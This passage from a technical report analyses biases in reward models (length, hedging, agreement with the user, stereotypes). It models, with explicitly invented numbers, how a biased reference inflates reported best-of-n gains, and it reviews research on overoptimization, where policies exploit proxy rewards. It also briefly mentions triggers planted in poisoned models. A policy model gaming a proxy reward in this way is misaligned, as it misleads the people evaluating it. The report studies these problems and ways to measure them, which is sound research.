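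h′ = h − (p · h)p.

If mistakes caused the accuracy gap between padded and short solutions, removing a "length" direction should not help much. Removing it raised the Qwen3 8B model's accuracy on padded solutions from 71.0% to 81.4% and barely changed its accuracy on short ones, so length explains most of that model's gap. The Llama 8B model's accuracy rose only from 67.7% to 69.8%, which is not statistically significant, so mistakes could still be the cause there.

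A model that penalizes padding in mathematics may still give longer answers higher scores elsewhere. Across the responses in RewardBench 2, the rank correlation between length and score was positive for all five models, from 0.27 for the Skywork Llama model to 0.61 for the DeBERTa model. This doesn't prove a bias, since longer responses may often be better in that data. For the newer Skywork models, the correlation alone would suggest a preference for length, while the padding test alone would suggest the opposite.

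Researchers have studied formatting far less. *reward-lens* compares how Skywork v0.2 and ArmoRM score plain and formatted versions of the same answer. It measures effects with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores. Skywork v0.2 scored formatted answers lower (d = −0.95), while ArmoRM scored them higher (+0.91). The models also differed on confident wording, which lowered scores from Skywork v0.2 (−2.08) and raised them from ArmoRM (+2.40). Each figure comes from two pairs of responses, and the paper treats the figures as showing direction only.

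The paper's study of the models' internals suggests why the two might differ. In Skywork v0.2, largely the same components contribute most to the score whether the pairs test helpfulness, safety, correctness or verbosity. In ArmoRM the overlap is only about half to two thirds, as one might expect from a model with 19 separate attribute scores. A feature such as bullet points could therefore raise a response's score on one ArmoRM attribute and lower it on another, with the net effect depending on the prompt. *reward-lens* doesn't test that explanation.

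### Confidence

The next test used multiple-choice questions from four datasets: 738 from PlausibleQA, 5,567 from BigBench, 7,468 from a version of GSM8K and 13,542 from MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects. Fein and colleagues wrote each answer in a direct form ("The answer is ...") and in a hedged form that began by admitting uncertainty. They argued that a model able to answer the question should rank the direct correct answer first, then the hedged correct one, a hedged wrong one and a direct wrong one.

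All five models broke this order. Hedging the correct answer cut accuracy by 22.6 points on average. The Skywork Llama model scored the hedged correct answer above the direct wrong one only 46% of the time on MMLU and only 27% on GSM8K. Its penalty for hedging depended little on whether it ranked the answers correctly. On MMLU questions where it ranked them wrongly, it still scored the direct form of the correct answer above the hedged form in 98.6% of cases.

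Removing the hedging direction with the method used for length reduced the Skywork Llama model's average loss from 27.1 points to 0.8. The model then scored the direct form higher on 65% of the MMLU questions it had ranked correctly and on 34% of those it had not, which is closer to how a well-calibrated judge would behave.

In a related test, the researchers appended "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to the correct answer and checked whether each model scored the higher labels best on questions it could answer. The rank correlation was 0.35 for the Skywork Llama model, 0.18 for the Qwen3 8B model and about zero for the DeBERTa model, where 1 is a perfect match.

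These tests use correct answers as the standard, but a reference model is supposed to represent people. If human judges also mark down hedged answers, a reference model that does the same is accurately reproducing a human bias. The audit includes no human choices on the same pairs, so there is no way to tell from it whether the model learned an error from people or acquired it some other way. The answers were also single sentences, unlike most chat responses.

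### Agreement with the user

Fein and colleagues tested whether the models favor responses that agree with the user by adding to each question a line in which the user suggested an answer. They kept only questions that the reward model had answered correctly without a suggestion, so a switch to the user's wrong answer could not be reasonable deference.

The models scored the user's wrong answer highest in 24% to 63% of cases (last column of the table). The Skywork 8B models did better than the other two families, but their rates varied a lot by subject. The Llama version scored the user's wrong answer highest on 51% of the GSM8K questions and 12% of those from PlausibleQA.

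Instability probably explains some of this. The Skywork Llama model had already scored the right answer highest in these cases without help, but when the user suggested that answer, it did so again 89% of the time. Adding a true line to the prompt therefore changed its top choice in about one case in ten, and some of the 31% may have the same cause. Instability can't explain the AllenAI model's result, because that model agreed with correct users 99.6% of the time and with wrong users 58% of the time.

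Removing a single direction did not fix this bias. On BigBench, it cut the Skywork Llama model's agreement with wrong users from 30.5% to 17.7%, but it also cut agreement with correct users, in cases where the model had been wrong, from 35.9% to 16.0%. The researchers conclude that these models represent agreement in much the same way as other features that signal a good answer.

*reward-lens* also tested Skywork v0.2 and ArmoRM for flattery and found that both strongly penalized it. That test again used two pairs per model, too few to show that the older checkpoints lack the bias.

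### Answer order and writing style

Fein and colleagues found two further biases that they believe earlier work had not described in reward models. One concerns the order of answer options. When the prompt listed four possible answers in a sentence, the four newer models tended to be more accurate if the correct one came first than if it came last. The gap varied by dataset, and for the Skywork Llama model it was 24 points on GSM8K and less than 2 points on MMLU.

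Another bias concerns which language model's style a response resembles. The researchers took 2,400 prompts, each with two responses from a pool of 24 language models. They measured how probable each response was according to ten open language models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. They subtracted the median of the other nine models from each model's value to measure how typical the response was of that model in particular. They then correlated this measure with the reward score.

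The correlation averaged only about 0.1 in size for every reward model, but for individual language models it reached 0.2 to 0.4 in either direction. The researchers roughly estimate that resemblance to one language model can account for 4% to 16% of the variation in how a reward model ranks responses. Some of that variation may reflect quality, since some language models give better answers than others.

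This sensitivity to style may help explain the bias that Skywork's developers suspected in ArmoRM, since ArmoRM is built on Llama 3 8B and the answers it favored came from Llama 3 8B. Earlier work that Fein and colleagues cite also found that reward models rank responses from their base model's family slightly higher on average.

### Social stereotypes

Ghazaryan and Dönmez tested Skywork v0.2 and ArmoRM, mainly on 2,123 pairs from StereoSet, a dataset in which each item has a short context and several possible next sentences. For example, after "My professor is a Hispanic man", the stereotypical continuation is that he came to the country illegally, and the anti-stereotypical one is that he is a legal citizen. The pairs cover race (976), profession (827), gender (242) and religion (78).

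A second test in the audit used 240 pairs of sentences from WinoGender that differ only in a pronoun, such as "the technician told the customer that he could pay with cash" and the same sentence with "she". The audit reports log-odds, which the table converts to percentages. An unbiased model would be near 50% in every column.

| Reward model | Gender stereotype scored higher | Profession | Race | Religion | All StereoSet pairs | Male pronoun scored higher (WinoGender) |
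|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork v0.2, 8B | 64% | 58% | 43% | 40% | 51% | 73% |
| ArmoRM, 8B | 67% | 61% | 46% | 46% | 54% | 49% |
| INF-ORM, 70B | 63% | 61% | 44% | 44% | 53% | 53% |
| InternLM2, 7B | 52% | 48% | 33% | 33% | 41% | 40% |
| Eurus-RM, 7B | 64% | 60% | 50% | 42% | 55% | 35% |

Skywork v0.2 appears almost perfectly balanced across all StereoSet pairs, at 51%, because opposite biases cancel out. The model favored stereotypes about gender and profession and avoided those about race and religion. The religion figures are the least certain because they rest on only 78 pairs. The wider group included 16 dedicated reward models and 11 chat models that can also produce scores. Of the 16 reward models, 12 significantly favored gender stereotypes, 12 significantly favored occupational ones, and none significantly favored the reverse in either category.

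Low bias on one of the two gender tests is weak evidence of low bias on the other. ArmoRM had the strongest preference for gender stereotypes among the five models on StereoSet, yet it treated "he" and "she" almost equally on WinoGender. Skywork v0.2 scored the male version higher in 73% of the WinoGender pairs, and the preference held across most of the 60 occupations.

Models that avoid stereotypes can also favor irrelevant text over coherent text. The audit paired stereotypical but coherent sentences with irrelevant ones, such as "The knee was bruised" after the line about the professor. Skywork v0.2, ArmoRM, INF-ORM and Eurus-RM scored the coherent sentence higher in 87% to 95% of pairs. InternLM2, which avoided stereotypes most, scored the irrelevant sentence higher in 56% of pairs. Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B, which is not one of these five models, did so in 69%.

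That preference is strange for a reward model, but in the earlier table from Frick and colleagues, which compares six reward models, the data labeled by the OffsetBias model produced the best policy. The chat prompts in that experiment are very different from bare sentence fragments, so a fault on fragments may not carry over to chat.

The results also depend on the prompt's wording. When Ghazaryan and Dönmez added an explicit instruction to continue the text, InternLM2 stopped preferring irrelevant sentences and chose the coherent one about 87% of the time. Skywork v0.2's preference for male pronouns fell from 73% to 61%, and ArmoRM's near-even result became 59% male. On WinoGender, rerunning identical inputs in batches of a different size changed 2% to 20% of decisions, depending on the model. The gender and profession preferences on StereoSet are more dependable, because they kept the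 same direction under both wordings wherever they differed from zero.

### What a high benchmark score leaves in place

Ghazaryan and Dönmez compared RewardBench scores with their own results for the 24 models that had both. RewardBench scores had a rank correlation of 0.80 with accuracy on pairs with a known right answer, which covered safety, moral norms and ethics. They also correlated with avoiding stereotypes about race (0.56) and religion (0.52). For gender the correlation was −0.37 and not statistically significant, and for the WinoGender result it was close to zero. Among the dedicated reward models, a preference for gender and occupational stereotypes appeared at every level of the ranking. A reference model chosen from the top of RewardBench will probably avoid racial stereotypes, but it may not avoid gender stereotypes.

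Even where the overall correlation is high, some high-scoring models are exceptions. The 27B Skywork v0.2 model scores higher on RewardBench than the 8B version (94.0 against 92.8). But on 1,000 pairs of stories that contrasted following a social norm with breaking it, the 27B model chose the norm-following story 65% of the time, compared with 91% for the 8B model.

RewardBench 2 scores do not reveal a reward model's bias against hedging. The Skywork V2 Llama model led the benchmark's leaderboard when Fein and colleagues ran their audit, yet a hedging phrase lowered its accuracy by 27 points. After the researchers removed the hedging direction, the model barely penalized admitted uncertainty, but its RewardBench 2 accuracy only changed from 89.4% to 89.3%. Removing the length direction also had little effect on its score (89.5%). The same change lowered the score of the AllenAI model, which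 had the largest penalty for padding, by about two points.

Some apparent failures turned out to be faults in the audit. INF-ORM-70B, which had the highest RewardBench score in the group, was right on only 48% of commonsense moral judgments. Ghazaryan and Dönmez then found that about half of their pairs joined unrelated stories. They rebuilt 954 pairs properly and asked for a morally acceptable action instead of posing a fixed question. INF-ORM-70B then scored 99.6% and Skywork v0.2 scored 97.6%.

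### What the base model contributes

Developers build a reward model on an existing language model, so it may inherit preferences from that model's pretraining as well as learn them from preference pairs. The audits offer only indirect evidence of this. Ghazaryan and Dönmez found that the correlation between RewardBench score and avoiding racial or religious stereotypes held mostly between base families, and fell to about zero when they compared each model only with others from its own family. They conclude that base family predicts avoidance of these stereotypes better than benchmark rank does. Families also differ in age and size, and newer models often share preference data, so this doesn't show that pretraining is the cause.

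The Skywork V2 models share a training pipeline but use different base models. Hedging reduced accuracy by similar amounts in the Llama and Qwen3 versions, both 8B (27 and 23 points). The two differed more in how well their preferred confidence labels matched their competence (0.35 and 0.18) and in how much the order of options mattered on GSM8K (24 and 7.5 points). The hedging penalty could therefore come from the shared training data, while calibration and order effects seem to depend more on the base model.

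INF-ORM-70B and Skywork v0.2 differ in gender preference on WinoGender despite sharing a base, Llama 3.1, and similar preference data. INF-ORM's developers used a version of Skywork's preference pairs with added ratings of how much better each preferred response was. The two models have nearly the same StereoSet profile, but on WinoGender, Skywork v0.2 scored the male version higher in 73% of pairs and INF-ORM-70B in 53%. Ghazaryan and Dönmez suggest that the direction of this bias is largely a quirk of each training run. If so, a researcher can't infer it from a model's base or training data and has to measure it in each checkpoint.

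## How an error in the reference reaches a study's results

The audits found that reward models overrate some features of a response and underrate others. Whether such a bias distorts a study depends on what the study optimizes. The calculation below shows when it does and by how much. It is this report's own illustration, and its numbers are invented.

### Three scores for one response

Suppose that every response to a prompt has three scores:

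- h is its value to people, averaged over many judges.
- g is the reference model's score. It equals h + b, where b is the reference's error on that response.
- p is the proxy's score.

The researchers can compute g and p, but not h or b, because they collected no human judgments. Only differences between scores matter, so a constant error would do no harm, and the damage comes from how b varies between responses.

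If the researcher uses best-of-n with p as the score, and the scores are jointly normal (each one, and any weighted sum of them, follows a bell curve), the selected response's proxy score is on average m(n)·σ(p) above the mean. Here σ(p) is the standard deviation of p across responses (earlier, σ was the function in the reward model's training formula), and m(n) is the expected highest value among n draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The value of m(4) is 1.03, m(16) is 1.766 and m(32) is 2.07.

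The next step is to find how much of that rise carries over to some other score u, such as h or g. Any such u splits into a part that moves with p and a remainder unrelated to p:

u = mean of u + [Cov(u, p) / σ(p)²] · (p − mean of p) + remainder.

Cov(u, p) is the covariance, which is positive when the two scores tend to be high together and negative when one tends to be high while the other is low. Choosing the highest p raises the part that moves with p. The remainder stays at zero on average, because p carries no information about it. So

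gain in u = m(n) · Cov(u, p) / σ(p).

*Exact Bayes Regret and Asymptotic Optimality in High-Dimensional Gaussian Bandits* (2026) uses the same split in a proof about an algorithm that repeatedly picks one of K options with normally distributed features. The expected maximum again applies only to the component along the direction the algorithm uses to choose.

With u = g, the formula gives the gain that a study reports. With u = h, it gives the gain that people would see. Since Cov(g, p) = Cov(h, p) + Cov(b, p), the difference between them is

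error in the reported gain = m(n) · Cov(b, p) / σ(p).

Errors in the reference bias the measured gain only if they covary with the proxy score p. Modest errors that the proxy has copied therefore make the gain wrong, while even large errors unrelated to p average out.

### A worked example

Suppose the reference rewards a feature f that people don't care about, such as heavy formatting, so that g = h + 0.5f and the reference's error b is 0.5f. The proxy learns this error from the reference's labels and adds its own random error e, so p = h + 0.5f + e. Assume h, f and e are independent, with means of 0 and variances of 1, 1 and 0.25. Gains are in standard deviations of human value.

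The variance of p is 1 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.5, so σ(p) is 1.225. Cov(h, p) is 1 and Cov(b, p) is 0.25, which makes Cov(g, p) 1.25. For the best of 16 responses,

reported gain = 1.766 × 1.25 / 1.225 = 1.80

true gain = 1.766 × 1 / 1.225 = 1.44.

The study overstates the improvement by 0.36, a fifth of the reported gain. That share doesn't depend on n. With 4 responses, the reported gain is 1.05 and the true gain is 0.84, and with 32 they are 2.11 and 1.69. More training data would improve the proxy by both measures but leave the share unchanged. With enough labels from the reference to eliminate e, the reported gain would be 1.97 and the true gain 1.58.

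Now suppose the team develops a mitigation that completely removes f from the proxy, leaving p = h + e. Its standard deviation is 1.118, and its covariance with both h and g is 1. The gain is 1.766 / 1.118 = 1.58, whether the reference or people do the scoring. The study therefore reports that the mitigation lowered the gain from 1.80 to 1.58 and concludes that it hurts, although true quality rose from 1.44 to 1.58. The reported gain is correct for the mitigated proxy but too high for the baseline.

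Studies that report win rates would have the same problem. If each method chose a response from its own 16 draws, the reference would score the unmitigated proxy's choice higher in about 58% of comparisons, but people would prefer the mitigated proxy's choice in about 56%.

The reversal doesn't depend on the weight of 0.5. If the reference and the proxy shared any other weight, removing f would still lower the reported gain and raise the true one.

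Tuning on the reference makes the problem slightly worse. Many mitigations have an adjustable strength, so suppose the proxy is p = h + cf + e and the researchers choose c. The best choice for people is c = 0, but the reference score is highest at c = 0.625, which gives f more weight than the reference does. This happens because the proxy measures h with noise and f without it, so relying a little more on f is an efficient way to raise g. Ono and colleagues tuned every method on the reference's judgements, which is fair between methods but favors settings like this if the reference is biased.

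| Proxy | Reported gain | True gain |
|---|---|---|
| h + 0.5f + e (learned the bias) | 1.80 | 1.44 |
| h + 0.625f + e (tuned on the reference) | 1.81 | 1.38 |
| h + e (bias removed) | 1.58 | 1.58 |

### The same reference does well on accuracy

A researcher who checked this reference against people on random pairs of responses would probably be satisfied with it. The correlation ρ between g and h is 1/√1.25, or 0.894. When two scores are jointly normal, they put a random pair in the same order with probability

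1 − arccos(ρ)/π,

which here is 85%.

The formula has a geometric meaning. A correlation of 0.894 is the cosine of 26.6 degrees, so the two scores can be drawn as directions in a plane, 26.6 degrees apart. The difference between two random responses is then an arrow pointing in a random direction, and each score is higher for one response or the other depending on whether the arrow is within 90 degrees of that score's direction. The scores disagree only if the arrow falls into one of two wedges, each 26.6 degrees wide, which together take up 15% of the circle.

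This 85% is agreement with the average opinion of many judges. Agreement with individual votes would be lower because people disagree with one another, so the 85% isn't comparable with the 60% to 70% that real reward models reach on Chatbot Arena votes.

Testing the proxy on held-back reference labels doesn't expose the problem either. In the example, the proxy that learned the bias matches 87% of those labels, and the proxy without it matches 80%. But the biased proxy agrees with people less often, 80% of the time compared with 85%.

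Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, published a close counterpart to this model, applied one step further along. They treat the proxy's score as the reference's score plus independent noise. From that they derive the share of the proxy's gain that is real and the share of pairs on which the two agree, which they leave as an integral and solve numerically. The integral equals the arccos formula above, so one quantity converts directly into the other:

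real share of the gain = cos²(π(1 − A)),

where A is the agreement rate. Applied to the reference and people, an agreement rate of 95% means that 98% of a reported gain is real. At 85% agreement the real share is 79%, and at 75% it is half. The share falls faster than the agreement rate because best-of-n selects for whatever raises the score, including the bias.

The conversion assumes that the proxy learned the bias as thoroughly as it learned quality, and that b is unrelated to h. The second assumption will often fail. For instance, if better answers tend to contain more detail, a reference that rewards detail has errors that rise with quality. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) shows that when a goal and the error in its measure are both normally distributed, positive covariance between them lowers the expected value of the goal at a given score, and negative covariance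 raises it.

In the worked example, a response that the reference scores 1 point above average is worth 0.80 to people. It would be worth 0.71 if b and h had a covariance of 0.25, and 1.00 if the covariance were −0.25. Agreement on random pairs would be 89% with the positive covariance and 83% with the negative one. A reference that agrees with people more often can therefore also exaggerate the size of an improvement more.

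### When the proxy learns the bias, and when it doesn't

The sign of Cov(b, p) determines how the reference's error distorts a study's results. That sign depends on the prompts, the proxy and the policy as well as on the reference, so the same bias can affect the results of one study but not another.

If the proxy learns the bias, Cov(b, p) is positive and the study reports a false gain, as in the worked example. This is likely when the bias concerns a feature that varies a lot between training responses and is easy for a small model to detect, such as length or formatting.

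A false gain of this kind requires the labels and the final scores to share the bias. If the reference supplied the labels but people judged the results, the study would correctly report 1.44. The bias would still have made the proxy worse, but the researchers would know how good it was. If people supplied the labels and the reference only judged, nothing would train the proxy to favor f, and the study would correctly report 1.58. Using a separate reward model as the judge helps to the extent that it doesn't have the same bias. A judge that rewards f half as strongly as the labeller, g₂ = h + 0.25f, cuts the overstatement from 0.36 to 0.18. A study that took its labels from ArmoRM and its final scores from Skywork-Reward might gain less than it appears to, since Skywork-Reward learned largely from ArmoRM.

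**The proxy fails to learn the bias.** Suppose the reference penalizes f, so that g = h − 0.5f, much as the newer Skywork models penalize padded solutions, and people are still indifferent to f. The training pairs vary too little in f for the proxy to learn the penalty. The proxy also keeps a mild tendency from its base model to reward f, so p = h + 0.5f + e. Cov(b, p) is now −0.25. People would see the same gain as before, 1.44, but the study reports 1.08.

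The proxy's own score rises by m(n)·σ(p), or 2.16. The researchers compare this with the reference score's rise of 1.08 and report that half of the apparent improvement was an exploit of the proxy. The real shortfall, caused by a fault in the proxy, is 0.72. The other 0.36, a third of the reported overoptimization, comes from the reference's penalty. If the proxy had a much stronger preference for f (a weight of 2), the reference score wouldn't rise at all while true quality rose by 0.77, which would look like a typical stall. But a proxy that bad would match the reference's labels no better than chance, so researchers would normally discard it before optimizing anything.

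If the proxy instead gives f no weight, Cov(b, p) is zero and the reported gain is right. A study can still overstate the proxy's shortfall if it compares the proxy with a ceiling. Wen and colleagues, for example, divide the gain in reference score from optimizing against the proxy by the gain from optimizing against the reference itself. For p = h + e, that ratio is 1.58 / 1.97, or 0.80, which suggests that the proxy misses a fifth of the available improvement. But the most that people could gain is 1.77, and the proxy misses about a tenth of that.

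**A bias unrelated to what the study optimizes doesn't shift the results on average.** Skywork v0.2 scores sentences with male pronouns higher in most of the audit's pairs. If a study optimizes summaries, and all 16 summaries of a post use the same pronouns, this preference adds the same amount to each score and cannot affect which summary wins. A bias toward a feature that varies between responses but is unrelated to the proxy's score also has no effect on average, although it makes the measurements noisier.

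An irrelevant preference also increases the standard deviation of the reference's scores. Dividing the scores by that standard deviation, as Gao and colleagues did, would reduce the mitigated proxy's gain in the example from 1.58 to 1.41. Every method's gain in a study shrinks by the same factor, so the methods' order doesn't change, but gains from studies with different references are no longer on the same scale.

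### Many studies that share one reference

Researchers often trust a finding more when several groups report it. If the groups all used the same reference, the repetition is weaker evidence than it seems.

Cochrane's handbook for systematic reviews of medical research distinguishes bias from imprecision. Imprecision is random error, which differs each time someone repeats a study. Bias is systematic error, so repeated studies reach the wrong answer on average. An error in a shared reference is bias in this sense.

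Let s be the standard deviation of the random error in one study, which comes from its choice of prompts, its training runs and so on. Let B be the typical size of the error that every study takes from the reference (formally, its standard deviation across the references that the field might have chosen). In the average of k studies, random errors partly cancel and the shared error doesn't:

variance of the average = B² + s²/k.

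With B = 0.1, s = 0.2 and k = 10, the variance is 0.01 + 0.004, so the real standard error is 0.118. A reviewer who treats the ten studies as independent calculates 0.2/√10, or 0.063, which is about half as large, and the gap grows as studies are added.

| Studies | Apparent standard error | Real standard error | How often a "95%" interval contains the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.224 | 92% |
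| 10 | 0.063 | 0.118 | 71% |
| 100 | 0.020 | 0.102 | 30% |

An older edition of Cochrane's handbook describes this outcome for medical trials, in which pooling invalid studies can produce a narrow confidence interval around the wrong estimate. In the current edition, *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses* (Deeks, Higgins and colleagues, 2026) describes the common practice of weighting each study by one over the square of its standard error, which gives larger studies more influence. Those standard errors don't include B, so the weights can't correct for it. Reviewers also check whether results differ between studies by more than chance would explain. Ten studies with the same error pass that check because they are all wrong by the same amount.

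Spreading the studies over several references would help more than running extra studies. With five references whose errors are independent, the real standard error of ten studies falls from 0.118 to 0.077. Ten further studies on the original reference would lower it only to 0.110. But the errors of public reward models are unlikely to be independent, because many of the models share training data and ancestors. If the errors of the five references have a correlation of 0.5 with one another, the standard error falls only to 0.100, less than half the reduction that independent errors would give.

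The formula ignores the variation in Cov(b, p)/σ(p) between studies with the same reference, which use different proxies, policies and prompts. The varying part behaves like extra random error, which does average out and which a reviewer can detect. The formula also leaves out the errors that studies share when they copy each other's prompts and base models, which B would have to include.

### Where the model stops applying

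In this model, every gain is a fixed multiple of m(n). Since m(n) always grows with n, a score that starts to rise never falls, so the model can't produce the rise and fall of an overoptimization curve. Gao and colleagues prove the equivalent result for a proxy that equals the reference score plus independent normal noise, in which case the expected reference score is a linear function of the proxy score. Because their measured curves did turn down, they concluded that either the noise was not of this kind or another factor was involved.

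A score that rises and then falls must be nonlinear. If people like some detail but dislike a lot of it, h contains a term in −f². The loss from that term grows roughly with the square of m(n) and eventually outweighs the linear gain. The reference score may also be nonlinear, but peak at a different point. The covariances don't capture the nonlinearity in either score, so they can't show whether the reference score peaks where people's preference would.

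The timing of the peak in the reference's score matters because a common remedy for overoptimization is to stop training early. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a theoretical study of proxies that differ from the true reward by a known angle, notes that stopping early always gives up proxy reward and can give up true reward as well. If a reference penalizes something people don't mind, its score may peak too soon, and a researcher who stops there gets a worse model than further training would have produced.

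Wen and colleagues found evidence that the shape of the curve depends on the reference. They trained ten reward models from the same base on the same preference pairs, after randomly reversing a different share of the labels for each model. They then used each model in turn as the reference, with the other nine as proxies. When the reference was the model trained on unaltered labels, the scores it gave barely fell, even under heavy best-of-n optimization (n up to 1,280). When the reference was the model trained with 15% of its labels reversed, scores dropped noticeably for nearly all the proxies. Swapping the reference thus changed whether the experiment showed overoptimization. The experiment had no human judges, so it can't settle which curve is closer to the truth, though the curve from the model trained on partly reversed labels is probably less accurate.

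The assumption of normal scores has some support. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* models best-of-n as a choice among independent normal draws guided by imperfect comparisons, and predicts that the best achievable gain grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of training comparisons. As that number rose from 600 to 300,000, the prediction explained 99% of the variation in the peak reference score for the study's smallest proxy. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well for that proxy, but the predicted form fitted significantly better for the two larger ones. These results concern only the reference's scores. The researchers leave a test with human preferences to future work, and nobody has shown that h, the score that matters most here, behaves the same way.

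The model fits reinforcement learning less well than best-of-n. Best-of-n chooses among responses the original policy would write anyway, so the relationships between features stay the same. Reinforcement learning changes the policy and can break those relationships. Gao and colleagues give an example in which length correlates with quality only because longer answers tend to be more informative. A policy trained on a proxy that rewards length can write longer answers without adding information. Cov(h, p), measured on the original responses, would then overstate the true gain, and a reference that also rewards length would not expose the overestimate.

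The normal model also spreads the reference's error smoothly over all responses, but some errors appear only on rare inputs, such as those containing a trigger planted in a poisoned model. On ordinary responses, the covariance between such an error and the proxy's score would be close to zero, so it would not reveal the error.

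## Which findings on overoptimization need a correct reference

An error in the reference distorts a study's estimate of how good a response is. But many findings on overoptimization are about how a small proxy fails to copy the reference that labelled its training data. These findings may not need the reference to match human preferences, just as a historian can study how scribes' mistakes build up in copies of a book whether or not the book is true.

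### The hard-target defence

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, liken human judgement to a very large reward model that a company training a chatbot has to imitate with a smaller proxy. A study in which a small proxy imitates a large reference reproduces this difficulty at a smaller scale. Coste and colleagues gave a similar reason for using a reference far larger than the proxy.

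Ackermann and colleagues' explanation of overoptimization shows why it may not matter who the labeller is.

1. The proxy trains on pairs written by the starting policy. Even with unlimited data, it can't represent the labeller exactly, so it settles on the compromise that fits best on those responses.
2. Optimization changes the policy, which begins to write different responses.
3. A different compromise would fit the new responses best, but the proxy still has the old one.
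4. The proxy's scores become less accurate, and the policy keeps optimizing them. More pairs from the starting policy would not help.

The argument requires only that the labeller is too complex for the proxy to represent exactly. If the proxy could, unlimited data would give it the right scores for every policy, and this cause of overoptimization would disappear.

The researchers illustrate the argument with a toy problem in which the true reward is a bumpy mathematical function over a square and the proxy is a tiny network with four hidden units. The policy's true reward rose at first and then fell. The researchers retrained the proxy on the same data, giving more weight to examples that the current policy was likely to produce. After three such stages, the policy was close to the best possible.

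If people are also too complex for any proxy to capture, findings about the gap between a proxy and its labeller should also apply when people do the labelling. This argument supports claims about the shape of the overoptimization curve and the effects of more data or a larger proxy, but not claims about how much optimization is safe or how much users benefit, which depend on what people think of the responses.

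### Ways a reference differs from people

The defence assumes that a reference is hard for a proxy to copy in roughly the same way that people are. This is doubtful when the proxy and the reference are closely related, as they were in Gao and colleagues' experiment. Ackermann and colleagues partly avoid this problem, because their Skywork reference is built on Llama and their proxies on Pythia and Qwen.

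A reference is also more consistent than people. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025) cites estimates that over a quarter of the labels in widely used human datasets, such as Anthropic's, are noise. *AlpacaFarm* (2023) simulated human annotators with language models and randomly reversed some of the labels. It reports that this noise caused most of the overoptimization seen under best-of-n, and that 25% was the lowest noise level tested that produced it. Gao and colleagues found overoptimization even with perfectly consistent labels, so noise isn't always necessary. But a perfectly consistent reference could hide overoptimization that human labels would cause.

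Ackermann and colleagues' argument also applies to the reference. The reference is a compromise fitted to people's choices on one set of responses, and a heavily optimized policy writes responses unlike those. When the reference's score then falls, the responses may have become worse, or the reference may have become unreliable.

Experiments with human judges show that at least some of the fall is real. Stiennon and colleagues found this for summaries. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), a policy trained by ordinary PPO did better in human evaluation after 79 steps and much worse after 158, while its proxy score kept rising.

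### Four rounds of labelling

A common remedy for overoptimization is to collect new labels on the policy's latest responses, retrain the proxy and optimize again. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested this over four rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. Their reference was the 7B AlpacaFarm model that Coste and colleagues used. The policy had 410 million parameters and the proxies had 70 or 160 million, so the reference was 44 to 100 times as large as the proxies.

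In each round, the current policy wrote pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions and the reference labelled them. The team then trained a new proxy and ran PPO against it for 6,000 steps. Every 300 steps, the reference scored the policy's responses to 2,000 other instructions. The team used eight random seeds for every setup except one, which had four.

The gap between the proxy's scores and the reference's scores narrowed with each round, and for most setups the gains levelled off after the third. Training each new proxy on all the pairs collected so far worked best. Beyond a KL divergence of about 200 nats, the first-round policy's average reference score fell below the starting policy's. When each round collected new labels and restarted from the starting policy, the score stayed positive even at high KL. Some overoptimization remained in every setup after four rounds.

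Gao and colleagues had used their reinforcement-learning formula to predict how repeated rounds would help. They assumed that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances covered in the rounds add up. Splitting a total distance d into k rounds then raises the final reference score by

β · d · log k.

The second round adds 0.69βd, the third 0.41βd and the fourth 0.29βd. The diminishing gains that Wolf and colleagues found loosely fit this pattern. However, the formula describes continuing from the previous round's policy, and that setup did worst. Its average reference score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds, and the team found that a badly overoptimized policy was hard to repair. The best setup instead returned to the original policy at the start of each round.

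Most of these findings need only a reference that is hard for a proxy to copy. New labels cover the kind of response that the policy now writes, so they should help a proxy copy any labeller. Extra data can't be the whole explanation, because proxies trained on only the latest 1,000 pairs also did much better than the first-round proxy, which was trained on 1,000 pairs too. The first round is a weak baseline, though, because Gao and colleagues' proxies needed about 2,000 pairs.

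Other conclusions need a correct reference, such as that three rounds are enough or that a policy stays safe up to some KL distance. Wolf and colleagues also write that the proxies come closer to "ground-truth preferences", which here means the AlpacaFarm model's preferences, including its mistakes. The reference's reliability matters more when there are repeated rounds. In a single-round study, the reference labels only the starting policy's responses, but from the second round on it labels optimized ones. If it misjudges those, the next proxy learns the errors from its labels.

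The averages don't show all of the remaining mismatch. The team also compared the full distributions of proxy and reference scores, after putting both on the same scale. The distributions moved apart again at high KL in every round, most rapidly in the first.

### How much data supports how much optimization

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* provides the most support for a finding that doesn't depend on the reference, because it derives the finding mathematically before testing it. Suppose the quality of each possible response is drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, a labeller compares M pairs, and a fraction p of all responses are suitable for a given prompt. Two limits then apply to any policy trained on those labels.

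A policy whose KL divergence from its starting point is at most K nats can't raise average quality by more than σ√(2K).

The data limit comes from which responses the labels cover. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The labels give no information about responses outside the comparisons, so on average those are no better than a random one. At best, a policy finds the best of the 2pM suitable responses, which yields at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

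Together, the limits give

gain ≤ σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

With p = 1, the data limit is 3.8σ for 600 comparisons and 5.2σ for 300,000, so 500 times as many labels raise it by 37%. The paper also proves that a suitable proxy can come within a constant factor of the bound. The result applies to any labeller whose judgements follow the true quality, including one who makes random mistakes according to the Bradley-Terry formula. The choice of labeller affects the result only through σ and the amount of noise.

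The experiment used Nvidia's 70B Nemotron model as the reference and Qwen3 proxies with 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B parameters. A 4B policy wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, which made 300 pairs per prompt. The researchers increased the dataset size M by adding prompts, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest all 1,000. They then applied best-of-n to 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 8 nats from the policy. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average reference score at any n.

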